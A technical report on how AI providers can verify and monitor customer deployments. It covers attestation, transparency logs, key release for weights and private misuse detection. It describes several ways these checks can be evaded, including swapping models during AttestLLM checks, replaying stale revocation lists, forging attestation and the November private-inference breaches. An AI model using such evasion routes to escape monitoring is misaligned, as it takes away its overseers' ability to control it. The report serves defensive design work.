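A hash can reveal a short or predictable value. It cannot be reversed, but anyone can hash every possible value and look for a match. A temperature from 0.00 to 2.00 in steps of 0.01 has only 201 possibilities, which an ordinary laptop can try in a fraction of a second. A setting that is either on or off takes at most two guesses. Guan warns about this problem for short requests. The option to hash only certain fields can make it worse, because if a client selected only the temperature, anyone could recover it from the hash.

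The remedy is to add a secret random number before hashing. If *T* is the temperature and *r* is a random number of 256 bits, the receipt contains

*C* = H(*r* ‖ *T*)

Someone who does not know *r* would have to try about 2²⁵⁶ random numbers for each temperature, which is impossible in practice. To prove the temperature later, the airline reveals *r* and *T*, and the provider recomputes the hash. The airline cannot claim a different temperature, because it would have to find another pair of values with the same hash. Cryptographers call *C* a commitment.

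The TEE should generate a new random number for each receipt. If it reused one, receipts with the same temperature would have the same commitment, so an observer could see when the airline changed the setting.

Guan also recommends a random value, but the paper's example puts it in the signed object beside the hash, so someone with the whole object could still guess the temperature. The temperature stays hidden only if the random value is kept out of the receipt until the airline wants to reveal the setting.

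For a temperature of 0.60, the options compare as follows:

| What the receipt contains | What the provider learns | Whether it can apply a stricter limit later |
|---|---|---|
| The value | 0.60 | Yes |
| A bare hash | 0.60, after at most 201 guesses | Yes |
| A hash with a secret random number | Nothing until the airline reveals both values | Only if the airline reveals them |
| "Policy satisfied" | One of the 71 values from 0.00 to 0.70 | No |

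The provider could ask for both "policy satisfied" and a commitment with every request. The provider would then learn little in normal use, but after an incident it could ask the airline to reveal particular settings. A contract would have to require the airline to keep the random numbers, because the commitments are useless without them.

Encryption is another option. In *Notarized Agents*, only the agent's owner can read the receipt, which contains hashes of the inputs and outputs instead of the text. *EigenAI* encrypts the full request and answer so that only the application's key can open them, and publishes the encrypted text with a receipt. In both cases, the airline would probably hold the key, so the provider would still need the airline's cooperation.

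### What the prototypes cost

| System | Stage | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Guan's receipts | Prototype with a simulated model | About 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds to verify an answer |
| Xie and colleagues' router | Prototype on AWS, tested with real AI services | 5.7 milliseconds for a small request and 183 for one of 4 MB |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues' reports | Prototype on Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100 | About 29 seconds for one answer or for a 50-question session, with Llama 3.1 8B |
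| Bicakci's signed records | Design only | None |

The measurements added about 29 seconds both to a single answer, which took 43.3 seconds instead of 14.5, and to a session of 50 questions, which took 256 seconds instead of 227. The software spent about 27 or 28 of those extra seconds hashing the model and other inputs, however many questions followed. A server that hashed the model once at startup would avoid nearly all of that delay on later requests.

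Producing the Intel and NVIDIA evidence took another 0.75 seconds for the single answer. If the airline handled two million requests a quarter, producing new hardware evidence for each would take about 17 days of computing time. In Bicakci's design, the TEE avoids this by creating a signing key when it starts. The attestation report authenticates the key, which the TEE then uses to sign individual records without needing a new hardware report for each.

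The TEE added only 2.0 milliseconds to the router's delay on a small request, compared with the 3.7 milliseconds the same program took outside a TEE. Large requests took longer because the software has to encrypt and copy every byte. Xie and colleagues sent 100 requests each to OpenAI, OpenRouter and Google's Gemini through the protected router, and all 300 succeeded.

Guan's figures are less informative about production use. All 100 measured runs passed verification, but they used one computer and a simple program in place of the model.

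A few related systems are already in use. Meta runs its private AI system in WhatsApp. Xie and colleagues list attested gateways from OpenGradient, RedPill and Phala, but criticise them for letting customers check the gateway only after sending it their prompts. According to Bicakci, Microsoft's Azure service publishes a policy that covers the system prompt as well as the model. These services show that companies can attest prompts and gateways commercially, but they are weaker evidence that companies can do the same for temperature limits, which would need a separate rule.

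### Public logs of approved software

A matching hash is useful only if the checker knows which hashes are approved. A provider could give a regulator one list and its customers another, or add a faulty version to the list after an incident. A **transparency log** makes this harder. It is a public record that a company can add entries to but is not supposed to delete entries from.

Meta's technical paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) describes a log run by the internet company Cloudflare. Before Meta releases a new program, model or system prompt, it sends Cloudflare a hash of the file. Cloudflare records the hash and returns a signature. A user's phone receives these signatures in the attestation evidence and does not connect if one is missing or invalid.

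Meta gives eligible researchers access to the programs but keeps the models and system prompts private. Outsiders can therefore see that a prompt has changed but can't read the prompt. If Grok had used a log like this in May 2025, the unauthorised edit would have needed a new entry before users' apps accepted it. The entry would have recorded the time of the change, and xAI's staff could have compared the entry with the prompts they had approved.

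Independent auditors can examine private prompts under confidentiality agreements. The security company NCC Group (2025) reviewed Meta's system, including the log's evidence for prompts. It also reviewed the prompt templates for summarising messages and for the model that checks the output.

Meta's log has no separate category for sampling settings. The system measures the configuration files of its main programs, so it would cover a temperature set in one of those files but not one sent with a request.

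Entries also expire, after weeks for the basic system software and months for models. Meta can withdraw a faulty version sooner by adding it to a revocation list, which it publishes every three hours. Each list is valid for 24 hours, so a dishonest operator might be able to keep using a withdrawn prompt for up to a day by presenting an old list.

The log also includes the identities of approved machines. According to heise online, Trail of Bits had found that the original attestation was not tied to Meta's own processors, so an attacker could have used a compromised AMD processor elsewhere.

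Meta's log is simpler than the Merkle tree logs that Bicakci recommends and Xie and colleagues use. In a Merkle tree, software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the resulting hashes in pairs, until one value remains. Changing any entry changes that final value. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies one hash for each level of the tree, or about 20 hashes for a million entries. The operator can also prove that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. With Meta's simpler log, users have to rely more heavily on Cloudflare to keep the record intact.

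Even a Merkle tree does not stop an operator from showing different logs to different people. To detect this, outside observers have to compare the final values they receive, which is easier for a public log with many users than for a private one between a provider and an airline.

For the airline's gateway, the provider could log the approved measurement and the policy file before sending each release. The airline could then check that it had received the same software as other customers, and a regulator could see when the provider approved a temperature limit of 0.7. Bicakci would prefer an independent body to maintain the list of approved configurations, because an organisation that maintains its own list can approve whatever it is already running.

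## Weights that decrypt only on approved machines

An airline that licenses a model could run the approved package, including its gateway, filter and temperature limit, on one server, then copy the weights to a second server that has none of these controls. The provider would receive valid attestation reports from the first server but might never learn about the second, because a report describes only the machine that produced it.

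If the model is closed, the provider can encrypt the weights so that such copies are useless without the decryption key. **Key release** means giving that key only to a machine that has passed attestation. The airline can still copy the encrypted files, but every server has to prove its configuration before it can run the model.

### How the key reaches the server

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, explains how to make weights decrypt only on approved machines. It mostly discusses clouds, but it also mentions running a model on a customer's premises without sharing the weights with the customer.

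The usual version of the design has two keys. A data key, *d*, encrypts the weights, *W*. A master key, *m*, encrypts the data key and stays in a key service:

*W*′ = Enc(*d*, *W*)

*d*′ = Enc(*m*, *d*)

The airline can keep *W*′ and *d*′ on ordinary disks, because it cannot read either without the master key. The server only has to send the short *d*′ to the key service, not the weights themselves. When a server starts, six things happen:

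1. The airline launches the approved software in a TEE and copies in the encrypted weights.
2. The software creates a temporary public key and a matching private key, which never leaves the TEE.
3. The hardware signs an attestation report that includes the measurement and the public key.
4. The software sends the report and *d*′ to the key service.
5. The key service checks the report. If the server passes, the service decrypts *d*′, encrypts *d* with the temporary public key and sends it back.
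6. The software recovers *d* with its private key and decrypts the weights inside the TEE.

The airline's network carries the reply in step 5, but the airline cannot read it. The approved software contains no secrets, because the airline could find them by taking the program apart.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key service to catch illicit decryption. The log would also give the provider a list of deployments. If the airline reported four servers and the log showed five different processors, the provider would know about the fifth and could refuse it a key next time. For especially risky models, they also suggest keeping the key service offline until someone needs to load the weights.

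Key release makes the attested gateway from the previous section much harder to avoid. The airline could otherwise run the model on servers where it hasn't installed the gateway, but with key release it has to accept the gateway's prompt template, temperature limit and filter to run the model at all. The airline could still serve passengers a different model, perhaps one with public weights, and claim that it was the provider's.

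### Where the key service runs

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three locations:

| Location | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's account with the cloud company that hosts the model | The cloud's key service may already support attestation | Someone who takes over the account, or the cloud company, can change the rules and decrypt the weights |
| A machine the provider owns | An attacker cannot simply edit the cloud's rules | The provider has to secure the connection and build the attestation checks correctly |
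| The TEE that runs the model | The key never leaves the protected hardware | It is difficult to build, partly because some TEEs have no lasting storage |

According to the paper, recommendations from the research organisation RAND effectively require the last option for models whose theft would be most dangerous. But if the whole key service ran on the airline's server, the provider would not automatically see key requests or be able to refuse them. A provider that wants to track self-hosted copies is therefore better off running the key service on its own machine or requiring each server to pass a separate check.

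### Risks that the design introduces

The paper assumes that an attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the network and the disks that hold the encrypted weights. Each party also treats the others as possible attackers. These assumptions fit a provider whose model an airline hosts itself, but the design still depends on the TEE, and the airline can physically open the server.

The physical attacks described earlier are therefore more damaging when attestation controls the release of a decryption key. With attestation alone, a forged report would normally mislead the provider about one server. With key release, the same report could also get the airline the key, and the airline could then keep a readable copy of the weights permanently. For the most dangerous models, RAND recommends TEEs that resist physical attacks, but Intel and AMD do not promise such resistance for their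 current server products.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe mistakes that could expose the weights even if the hardware worked perfectly:

- **Loose control of the rules.** An employee who cannot decrypt the weights but can edit the key service's rules can simply grant themselves access.
- **Old software.** If a provider retires a version with a security hole but leaves it on the approved list, an attacker can start that version, break into it and take the weights.
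- **Debug mode.** A TEE running in this mode lets its operator watch the program, so the key service must refuse it.
- **Shared keys.** If one key protects many copies of a model, its theft exposes all of them.
- **Stolen files.** An attacker can store encrypted weights for years in case the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption. A self-hosting customer already has the files.
- **Leftover copies.** Readable weights from training may remain on the provider's own systems, where they could be easier to steal.

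### What Google's on-premises Gemini reports

Google offers its Gemini models on customers' premises through Google Distributed Cloud. One version stays connected to Google, and another is air-gapped, meaning it runs without an outside connection.

For the connected version, the customer buys a Dell server with eight NVIDIA GPUs in an exact configuration that Google has certified, and a Google technician installs the software. Google Cloud's *Installation requirements* tells customers to give Google the server's service tag, its disk identifiers and their own access keys for Intel's attestation certificates.

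The model runs inside protected virtual machines. According to Google Cloud's *how it works*, these machines send Google an attestation "heartbeat" over the internet. If Google receives no heartbeat for more than 30 minutes, the machines shut down until it resumes.

Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* states that this arrangement protects the weights and the prompts. Google's pages do not describe a key service, so it is unclear whether each restart requires a new key.

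In the connected version, Google gets only part of the deployment configuration. It can identify the server and knows whether the server is passing attestation. It also knows which model the customer has chosen, because the customer deploys it through a Google Cloud project. But Google Cloud's *Create and manage endpoints* shows applications sending requests, including the system prompt, over the local network, and its *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* says customers can keep all their data on their premises.

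One possible exception is the open connection that the server needs to a "recitation check service". The installation page does not explain what information the server sends. The name suggests that the service looks for answers that repeat training material, which would require at least some information about the answers. Customers must also enable Google's logging, monitoring and metering services, but this does not show that Google receives their prompts.

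The air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud has no live connection for reporting to Google. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud*, reported in October that Gemini 3.5 Flash was generally available on it. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Google Distributed Cloud supports confidential computing on processors and GPUs and gives customers audit logs. The customer can therefore examine its own deployment, but Google would see the logs only if the customer sent them.

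Cirrascale, which rents out AI servers, sells Gemini on a single air-gapped machine. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, said in VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) that the model exists only in memory that empties when the power goes off. He also said that if someone tampers with the machine's protections, it shuts down and has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. Driggers was promoting a new product, and he did not explain how an air-gapped machine reloads the model after a power cut.

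### NVIDIA's design for other providers

NVIDIA has published a design that other companies can use. In its *Architecture Summary*, the provider supplies encrypted weights and a locked-down software image, and a key service releases the decryption key after attestation. Its *Confidential AI Solutions* lists SpaceXAI and the voice AI company Deepgram among the developers whose models run on customers' premises with NVIDIA's technology.

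This design protects the weights but does not automatically let the provider see how the customer uses the model. According to NVIDIA's *Conclusion*, the provider controls the keys, and the customer controls inputs, outputs and the collection of usage data.

| Product or design | Protection for the weights | What the provider learns while the model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Connected Gemini | Protected virtual machines that shut down without a heartbeat | The server, the model and whether attestation succeeds, but apparently not the system prompt or temperature |
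| Air-gapped Gemini | Confidential computing | Nothing, unless the customer shares its records |
| NVIDIA's design | Key release after attestation | That a server passed when it requested the key, plus any usage data the customer shares |

None of these arrangements clearly reports the settings in the running example to the provider. In NVIDIA's design, however, the provider controls the software image, so it could include a gateway that enforces the prompt template and temperature limit. The provider could then rely on those rules being enforced, even though it wouldn't receive any requests.

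### Renewing and withdrawing keys

If a server gets its key once and runs for a year, the provider's evidence is a year old by the end. The provider can keep the evidence recent by making each key expire. The software in the TEE then erases the key and the decrypted weights when the key expires, unless the server has passed attestation again. The provider can stop the model by refusing to renew the key, and needs no other access to the server to do so.

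How long each key lasts determines how quickly the provider can stop the model and how long the airline can run it without a connection. Suppose each key lasts *L* hours and the server renews it every *r* hours. If the provider withdraws permission just after a renewal, the model can run for another *L* hours. If the connection fails just before a renewal, the airline has *L* − *r* hours to fix it.

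| Key lasts | Server renews | Outage the airline can always survive | Longest the model can run after the provider withdraws permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Every 15 minutes | 45 minutes | 1 hour |
| 24 hours | Every 6 hours | 18 hours | 24 hours |
| 30 days | Every 7 days | 23 days | 30 days |

Google's 30-minute limit is stricter than any of these. With any time limit, the software needs a clock that the airline cannot slow down. Otherwise, the airline could make a one-day key last for months.

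Renewal also forces customers to update. If the provider finds a security hole, it can remove the old version from the approved list, and every server then has to install a new version before its current key expires.

An air-gapped site can renew its key by hand. The TEE saves its attestation report and temporary public key to a file, and an employee carries the file to a connected computer. The key service returns a new data key that only the same TEE can decrypt, so the employee cannot use it on another server.

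The report still needs a nonce from the provider to show that it is recent. To save a trip, the provider could send the next nonce along with each new key. But the airline could then produce the next report any time after receiving the nonce, so with monthly renewals, the report could be a month old when it arrived.

Some customers want to stay disconnected for much longer. Google plans to offer Gemini on Google Cloud Dedicated, a service that local companies operate for customers in Europe and elsewhere. The operator can run the system for up to 12 months without a connection to Google and can block updates in extreme cases, according to *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* (葉, 2026). If Gemini's keys also lasted 12 months, Google might have to rely on year-old evidence and be unable to retire a faulty version. Google has not announced a launch date.

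### AttestLLM checks the model instead of the machine

Key release stops a protected model from running on an unapproved machine. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is instead designed to block unapproved models on a protected device, such as a phone, to protect device makers from resellers who replace the built-in model.

The device maker slightly adjusts each layer of the approved model so that the layer produces a secret pattern, or watermark, when given certain test inputs. These changes barely affected the model's performance in the researchers' tests. On the device, the model runs in ordinary memory. By default, a timer in the TEE starts a check after every 100 tokens. The TEE copies in a few randomly chosen layers, checks each for the watermark, and resets the device if a layer fails.

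Checking only a few layers saves time but gives an altered model a chance to escape. If *t* of a model's *N* layers are wrong and each check covers *k* layers, the chance of passing *r* checks is

*P* = [C(*N* − *t*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)]ʳ

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The Qwen3 8B model has 36 layers. If someone altered four of them and each check covered four, the altered model would pass one check about 61% of the time. It would pass ten checks, which cover 1,000 tokens, only about 0.7% of the time.

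Zhang and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 15 billion parameters on an Arm processor, the type found in most phones:

| Method | Added time per token, 4-bit models | Added time per token, 8-bit models | Added energy, 4-bit models | Added energy, 8-bit models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttestLLM | 9.3% | 8.3% | 7.3% | 7.0% |
| Running the whole model in the TEE | 472.8% | 626.3% | 87.8% | 247.2% |

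The second row applies to phone-like devices, whose TEEs normally have only 10 to 32 megabytes of memory. It is a poor guide to the overhead of protected virtual machines on servers, which have far more memory.

A reseller could try to evade AttestLLM by presenting the approved model during checks and using another to generate answers. To prevent this, the hypervisor monitors the memory that holds the running model and confirms that it contains the model AttestLLM checked. This defence assumes that the operating system has not been tampered with, which is reasonable for a phone that verifies its software at startup. An airline controls the operating system on its own server, so the provider could not assume the same there.

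AttestLLM also does not keep the weights secret or check the system prompt or temperature. A provider could in principle combine it with key release. Key release would restrict the approved model to approved machines, and AttestLLM would prevent those machines from running any other model.

### Public and stolen weights

Key release works only while nobody outside the TEE has a readable copy of the weights. OpenAI cannot use it to find out who is running gpt-oss, because anyone can already run that model without a key. A publisher could offer an attested version alongside the public files, and some deployers might choose it to reassure their users, but a deployer that wanted to avoid checks would use the public files.

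Stolen weights create the same problem for a closed model. If a provider had 500 self-hosting customers and each had an independent 0.1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

These illustrative figures show why a small risk at each site can still be serious for the provider. After a leak, the provider could protect its next model with new keys, but it would have to assume the worst configuration for the leaked one, as it would with public weights.

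### What the airline gives up

Many organisations host a model themselves to avoid depending on another company, and expiring keys bring back some of that dependence. If connected Gemini loses its internet connection, the model stops after half an hour, even if the application using it is in the same building.

The provider also gains a way to shut the model off remotely. Anthropic told the Department of Defense that it had no kill switch for Claude, but a key that Anthropic had to renew would effectively be one. A government order like the one behind Claude Fable 5's withdrawal from Bedrock in June could also force the provider to stop renewing keys for customers abroad.

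A contract could reduce these risks. The provider might promise to keep renewing the key for 30 days after a dispute begins, except in the case of an urgent security flaw. An independent company could check the attestation reports, so that both sides would know whether the server had failed attestation or the provider had refused to renew the key. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes a similar check already available in Google's cloud, where Intel's verification service can check a protected environment before it receives encryption keys. An independent check would not force the provider to release the key.

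A third party could hold a spare key in case the provider went bankrupt. That would help the airline, but it would give thieves another place to steal the key from.

The airline also has to trust the sealed software with its passengers' data. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* warns that the design does not protect against a malicious software image from the provider. To address this, Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting every party inspect the source code and rebuild the program to check that the result matches the sealed software.

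For a booking assistant, a key that lasts about a week seems a fair compromise. The airline could survive most outages, and its staff could take bookings if the assistant stopped, while the provider would get new evidence every few days. A hospital or military customer that could not accept a shutdown would need a much longer-lasting key. The provider could still protect its weights but would know much less about the current configuration.

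## Monitoring records the provider cannot read

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced systems that check a customer's prompts and the model's answers for misuse without the provider's staff reading them. The customer controls the records, and the provider's software searches them. OpenAI previewed its version, Private Safety Processing, in August, and Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September.

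### How Private Safety Processing works

Suppose someone steals the airline's API key and spends a week sending 40 requests that each look like ordinary security research. If the airline has zero data retention, OpenAI's classifiers judge each request separately and OpenAI keeps none of them, so it may never notice the pattern. According to OpenAI's August preview, the new system would handle the same week as follows:

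1. The airline's prompts and answers go into storage that the airline controls.
2. OpenAI's automated systems examine related requests together.
3. If they find signs of misuse, the airline receives the full alert, and OpenAI receives only its category and severity.
4. OpenAI uses that signal to decide whether to act against the account.
5. The airline investigates using its own records, and can share some of them with OpenAI if it wants to appeal.

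OpenAI's staff do not get the text even after an alert, though the exception for images under ordinary zero retention also applies here. The system is for businesses and API customers, and The Next Web reports that it does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans.

By late November, OpenAI's API documentation listed two versions. Under Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing, the customer must set up its own storage and meet further technical requirements. Under Private Retention, formerly called "Eyes Off", OpenAI keeps the encrypted logs itself, as described earlier. After giving written notice, OpenAI can move a customer to Private Retention by making a model ineligible for zero retention. The documentation does not restrict such moves to cases of severe risk, although it does restrict moves to Safety Retention in that way.

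Records kept under Private Retention may also be incomplete. OpenAI says it may retain flagged content and "a sample of requests" for automated review, but its documentation does not give the percentage sampled. If it were 5%, and no classifier had flagged any of the thief's 40 requests, the log would contain about two of them. That would make it difficult to find a pattern made up of requests that each look harmless.

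### Who holds the keys

In August, OpenAI said that when it stored a customer's records, the customer would control the encryption keys and OpenAI's staff would have no copy. When it later described Private Retention, it said that the logs are encrypted but not who holds the keys. Private Retention also allows human review where the law requires it, so somebody must be able to decrypt the text for a reviewer.

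Customer-controlled keys do not necessarily stop the provider's software from reading the data. OpenAI already sells a separate product, Enterprise Key Management, which resembles the two-key design for protecting weights, with the roles reversed. The customer holds the master key, which OpenAI says always stays outside its systems. When OpenAI needs the content, it asks the customer's key service to decrypt the data key, so the customer has to let OpenAI call the service's encrypt and decrypt functions.

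OpenAI's software can read the content until the customer withdraws that permission. Private Safety Processing may use a similar arrangement, since software needs some readable form of the text to search it for signs of a cyberattack. How the text is protected during the search therefore matters at least as much as who holds the master key.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes three options, which a customer can turn on separately:

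- storing the records in its own cloud account, for example in Amazon S3;
- encrypting them with its own keys;
- having only automated systems, and no Anthropic staff, review them.

A customer that chose the first option without the third would presumably still be subject to human review by Anthropic.

Automated systems examine a rolling window of the customer's traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for stolen credentials. They send flags directly to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. Anthropic says more than 100 customers helped with the design. Many wanted their own staff to review flagged text because strict rules govern who may see it, as with privileged legal documents.

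The length of the window limits what the software can find. If the software needs 20 related requests to recognise an attack and the window is 30 days, it will miss an attacker who sends one request every two days, because the window will never hold more than about 15 of them. Anthropic's announcement does not say how long the window is.

The safeguards are meant to work the same way on Anthropic's own API and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic does not charge for them, but customers pay their cloud company to store, read and write the records, and to move data out of its storage ("data egress"). The egress charge suggests that, in at least some cases, the records leave that storage for analysis. A bank quoted in the announcement says it keeps custody of its data "while Anthropic operates the detection".

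### What Anthropic itself learns

In its announcement, Anthropic says that the customer receives the flags. It does not say whether Anthropic also receives a copy, a category or even a monthly total, or how it would act against an account after a flag. OpenAI says that it receives a signal and may use it for enforcement.

The difference matters most when the customer is the attacker. If someone has stolen the airline's key, the airline has good reason to investigate a flag and cancel the key. But if the airline's own managers were using Claude to break into a competitor's systems, the flag would go to the people responsible, who might learn from it what to avoid. Anthropic's real-time classifiers could still block individual requests, but a safety case should not assume that Anthropic would detect a pattern spread across many of them.

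In August, before Anthropic announced its system, Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert (CBINEWS, *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026). Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer holds the case and receives the alert as well.

| | OpenAI, zero retention version | OpenAI, Private Retention version | Anthropic |
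|---|---|---|---|
| Where the records are | Storage the customer controls | OpenAI's infrastructure, encrypted | The customer's cloud account, if it chooses |
| Who receives an alert | The customer in full; OpenAI gets the category and severity | The August preview described the same split | The customer; Anthropic's share is unspecified |
| When the provider's staff may read text | If the customer shares it | If the law requires it | Never, if the customer chooses fully automated review |
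| Status in late November | Documented for API customers who qualify | Documented for API customers | Rolling out in phases |

OpenAI had planned to begin its rollout in September, and by November its documentation included a setup guide and a technical white paper. Anthropic had aimed for broad availability in the autumn, but on 26 November 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026) still described its rollout as phased. Companies must apply, and the request form, Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, states that applying does not guarantee access.

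### What attestation would add

A customer has to trust that the monitoring software sends the provider only what it is supposed to. Gogia considers the design entirely workable and sees verification as the difficult part. He also points out that any system that detects behaviour over time must retain some information.

Even a short signal can reveal a lot if the provider can change what the software looks for. Suppose the software can return only a yes or no about the airline's records. Someone at the provider could check whether the records mention a merger, then whether the other company is European, and so on. Twenty such answers can distinguish about a million (2²⁰) possibilities. The customer therefore needs to know what the software can check for, and to find out if that changes.

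Attestation could provide that evidence, as it does for Meta's private AI system in WhatsApp.

OpenAI's August preview of Private Safety Processing does not mention attestation, but two other sources suggest that the company is moving toward it. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) lists the white paper among the forerunners of a newer OpenAI product that uses confidential computing. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that confidential computing and remote attestation can support strong safety checks without routine access by staff. None of these sources establishes that a customer using Private Safety Processing can check an attestation report today.

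### Private Inference

Even with zero retention, OpenAI's machines receive each request in readable form. Its newer product, Private Inference, is designed to prevent OpenAI from reading requests at all. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on 25 November that a small group of customers was testing it. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that prompts and answers stay encrypted while the model processes them inside "attested confidential environments". OpenAI lists the product as an alpha version and has not given a date for general release. According to 凤凰网, it had not announced a price either.

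*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* describes similar, earlier services from Apple and Meta, which are supposed to hide user data even from an employee with full administrative access to the servers.

In a service of this kind, the airline's software would first check an attestation report from OpenAI's server, then encrypt the passenger's message so that only the approved program inside the TEE could read it. The hardware works much as it would on the airline's own server, but the parties have changed places:

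| | Licensed model on the airline's server | Private Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Who operates the machine | The airline | OpenAI |
| Who checks the attestation report | The provider | The airline |
| What the TEE protects | The weights and the approved settings | The prompts and answers |
| Effect on the provider | It gains evidence about a deployment it could not inspect | It can no longer read requests it used to receive |

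In their joint paper, Anthropic and Pattern Labs call these the "confidential model" and "confidential data" aspects. A provider can want both. For example, it might use a TEE to protect its weights at the airline and also sell the airline a private service that runs on the provider's own machines.

With Private Inference, OpenAI loses some of the visibility that makes a direct API easier to check than other routes, because only software inside the TEE can compare a system prompt with the approved version. OpenAI writes that software, so it could still control a setting it can no longer see.

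### Which safety checks run inside

As Faisal and 凤凰网 report them, OpenAI's public descriptions of Private Inference do not list the safety checks that run inside the sealed environment. Faisal describes Private Safety Processing as a companion to Private Inference that scans for misuse, but does not explain how the two exchange data. It is therefore unclear whether the classifiers that sort requests by risk, or the system that monitors GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and actions, also cover private requests.

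There is no technical reason to leave such checks out. NCC Group's (2025) review of Google's Private AI Compute, a comparable service, covered "AI Safety Modules" but not the AMD-based confidential computing platform underneath. Meta's system also includes a model that checks the output.

A classifier inside the TEE could read a request, block the answer and report only a category to OpenAI. To recognise the thief's 40 requests, it would also need records of the earlier ones, which it could store encrypted in the airline's account and decrypt only inside the TEE. This would combine OpenAI's two products, but OpenAI has not said publicly that they work this way.

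Updating a sealed classifier would be harder than updating an ordinary one. Suppose OpenAI discovers a new jailbreak on Monday and releases a better classifier that evening. The new program has a different measurement, so a customer that insists on auditing every version might not accept it for a week. Until the audit was finished, OpenAI would have to either let the customer keep using the weaker version or stop serving that customer. Approving updates automatically would avoid the delay, but the customer would be less protected against a harmful update.

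Tetali lists software updates, incidents and appeals among the unsolved problems. Incidents are difficult because engineers normally investigate a fault by looking at the requests that caused it. If private customers started receiving garbled answers, OpenAI would have to find the cause from error codes, its own test prompts and whatever the customers agreed to send.

### Breaches at smaller companies

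Several smaller companies already sell private inference, and Miller's account of their problems in November is a warning for larger ones. One of them, Phala, runs models only inside TEEs. The routing service OpenRouter disconnected three companies, apparently including Phala, after HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them. The breached Phala server had been running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. Phala had been getting most of its traffic from OpenRouter, 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, and got none from it after 11 November.

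At NEAR AI, the TEE worked, but the software running inside it was insecure. The company used SGLang, a popular program for serving models, which has a function for updating the weights. That function can run incoming data as code, so SGLang's developers intended an administrator's password to protect it, but NEAR AI never set one. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker exploited a second flaw, in the company's own software, and ran malicious code inside the TEE.

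An outside reviewer, the company teemoon, almost caught the problem in August. It noted that the functions had no password, but missed that one of them could run code and missed the flaw that let the attacker reach that function. Miller knows of only one professional audit of this group of companies' software, from 2025, and says most reports come from volunteers.

OpenAI has far more money for security than these companies, so their record is weak evidence about how often OpenAI's service will fail. But OpenAI's customers, like theirs, would still need someone competent to read the program that an attestation report identifies. If OpenAI published the code for its sealed environment and paid independent auditors to examine each major version, customers would have a much better reason to trust the reports.

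### False alarms and appeals

Serious misuse is rare, so even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. If the airline had a million conversations a month and 100 involved serious misuse, a classifier that caught 90 of those and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would raise about 1,000 false alarms. About one in twelve of its flags would be correct.

A person who reads the flagged conversations can dismiss most false positives. Anthropic gives this as a reason for involving the customer's staff, who can also confirm real misuse. OpenAI sees only each alert's category and severity, so it cannot tell an attack from a security team testing the airline's own website. It could reduce the harm by acting only on repeated or severe alerts, but a large customer that runs many innocent tests might still lose access.

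OpenAI responds that the customer can look into the alert and share information to clear up a mistake. That is fair to customers that are free to share, but a law firm may have no right to show OpenAI the privileged documents that would prove its innocence. Gogia points out that zero retention moves the work of investigation to the customer. He also notes that OpenAI's system detects misuse but is not a forensic record, and that OpenAI has never claimed it was.

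Banks helped design the rules on access. Eight members of an industry group for systemically important institutions worked with Anthropic on questions including "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look", according to the group's chief executive, Scott DePasquale, quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Anthropic's announcement does not describe an appeals process. Customers may not need one if Anthropic never acts on the flags, but its real-time classifiers can also make mistakes.

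A dishonest customer can also abuse an appeal by choosing which records to share or editing them first. The provider could prevent this by keeping a hash of every record, protected with a secret random number as in the receipts described earlier. At 32 bytes each, hashes for two million requests would need only 64 megabytes. Neither company's announcement mentions such a check.

### Could these systems report configuration?

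Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced a report on how a deployment is configured. OpenAI's signals describe a type of activity, and Anthropic lists serious misuse and stolen credentials. If an airline turned off its output filter, that would probably not trigger OpenAI's signals or fall into either of Anthropic's categories.

A report on the four clauses of the running example would still be simple to produce. Software that can search for cyberattacks can also compare a system prompt with an approved version. A daily report that gives a pass or fail for each clause would have only 16 possible values, so the provider would learn very little about the airline's business from it.

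| Clause | What stored records would add on a direct API | What would be possible under Private Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot M | Nothing, because the provider already knows the build | OpenAI chooses the sealed software, and attestation could let the airline confirm the build |
| Approved system prompt | Software could search for past changes | Software inside the TEE could compare the prompt and report the result |
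| Temperature of 0.7 or lower | Little, because the provider can already reject a higher value | Software inside the TEE could reject a higher value |
| Output filter on | Signs that the airline's filter was off, if the airline also stored the filter's decisions | A filter inside the TEE could block answers, but one on the airline's machines would remain invisible |

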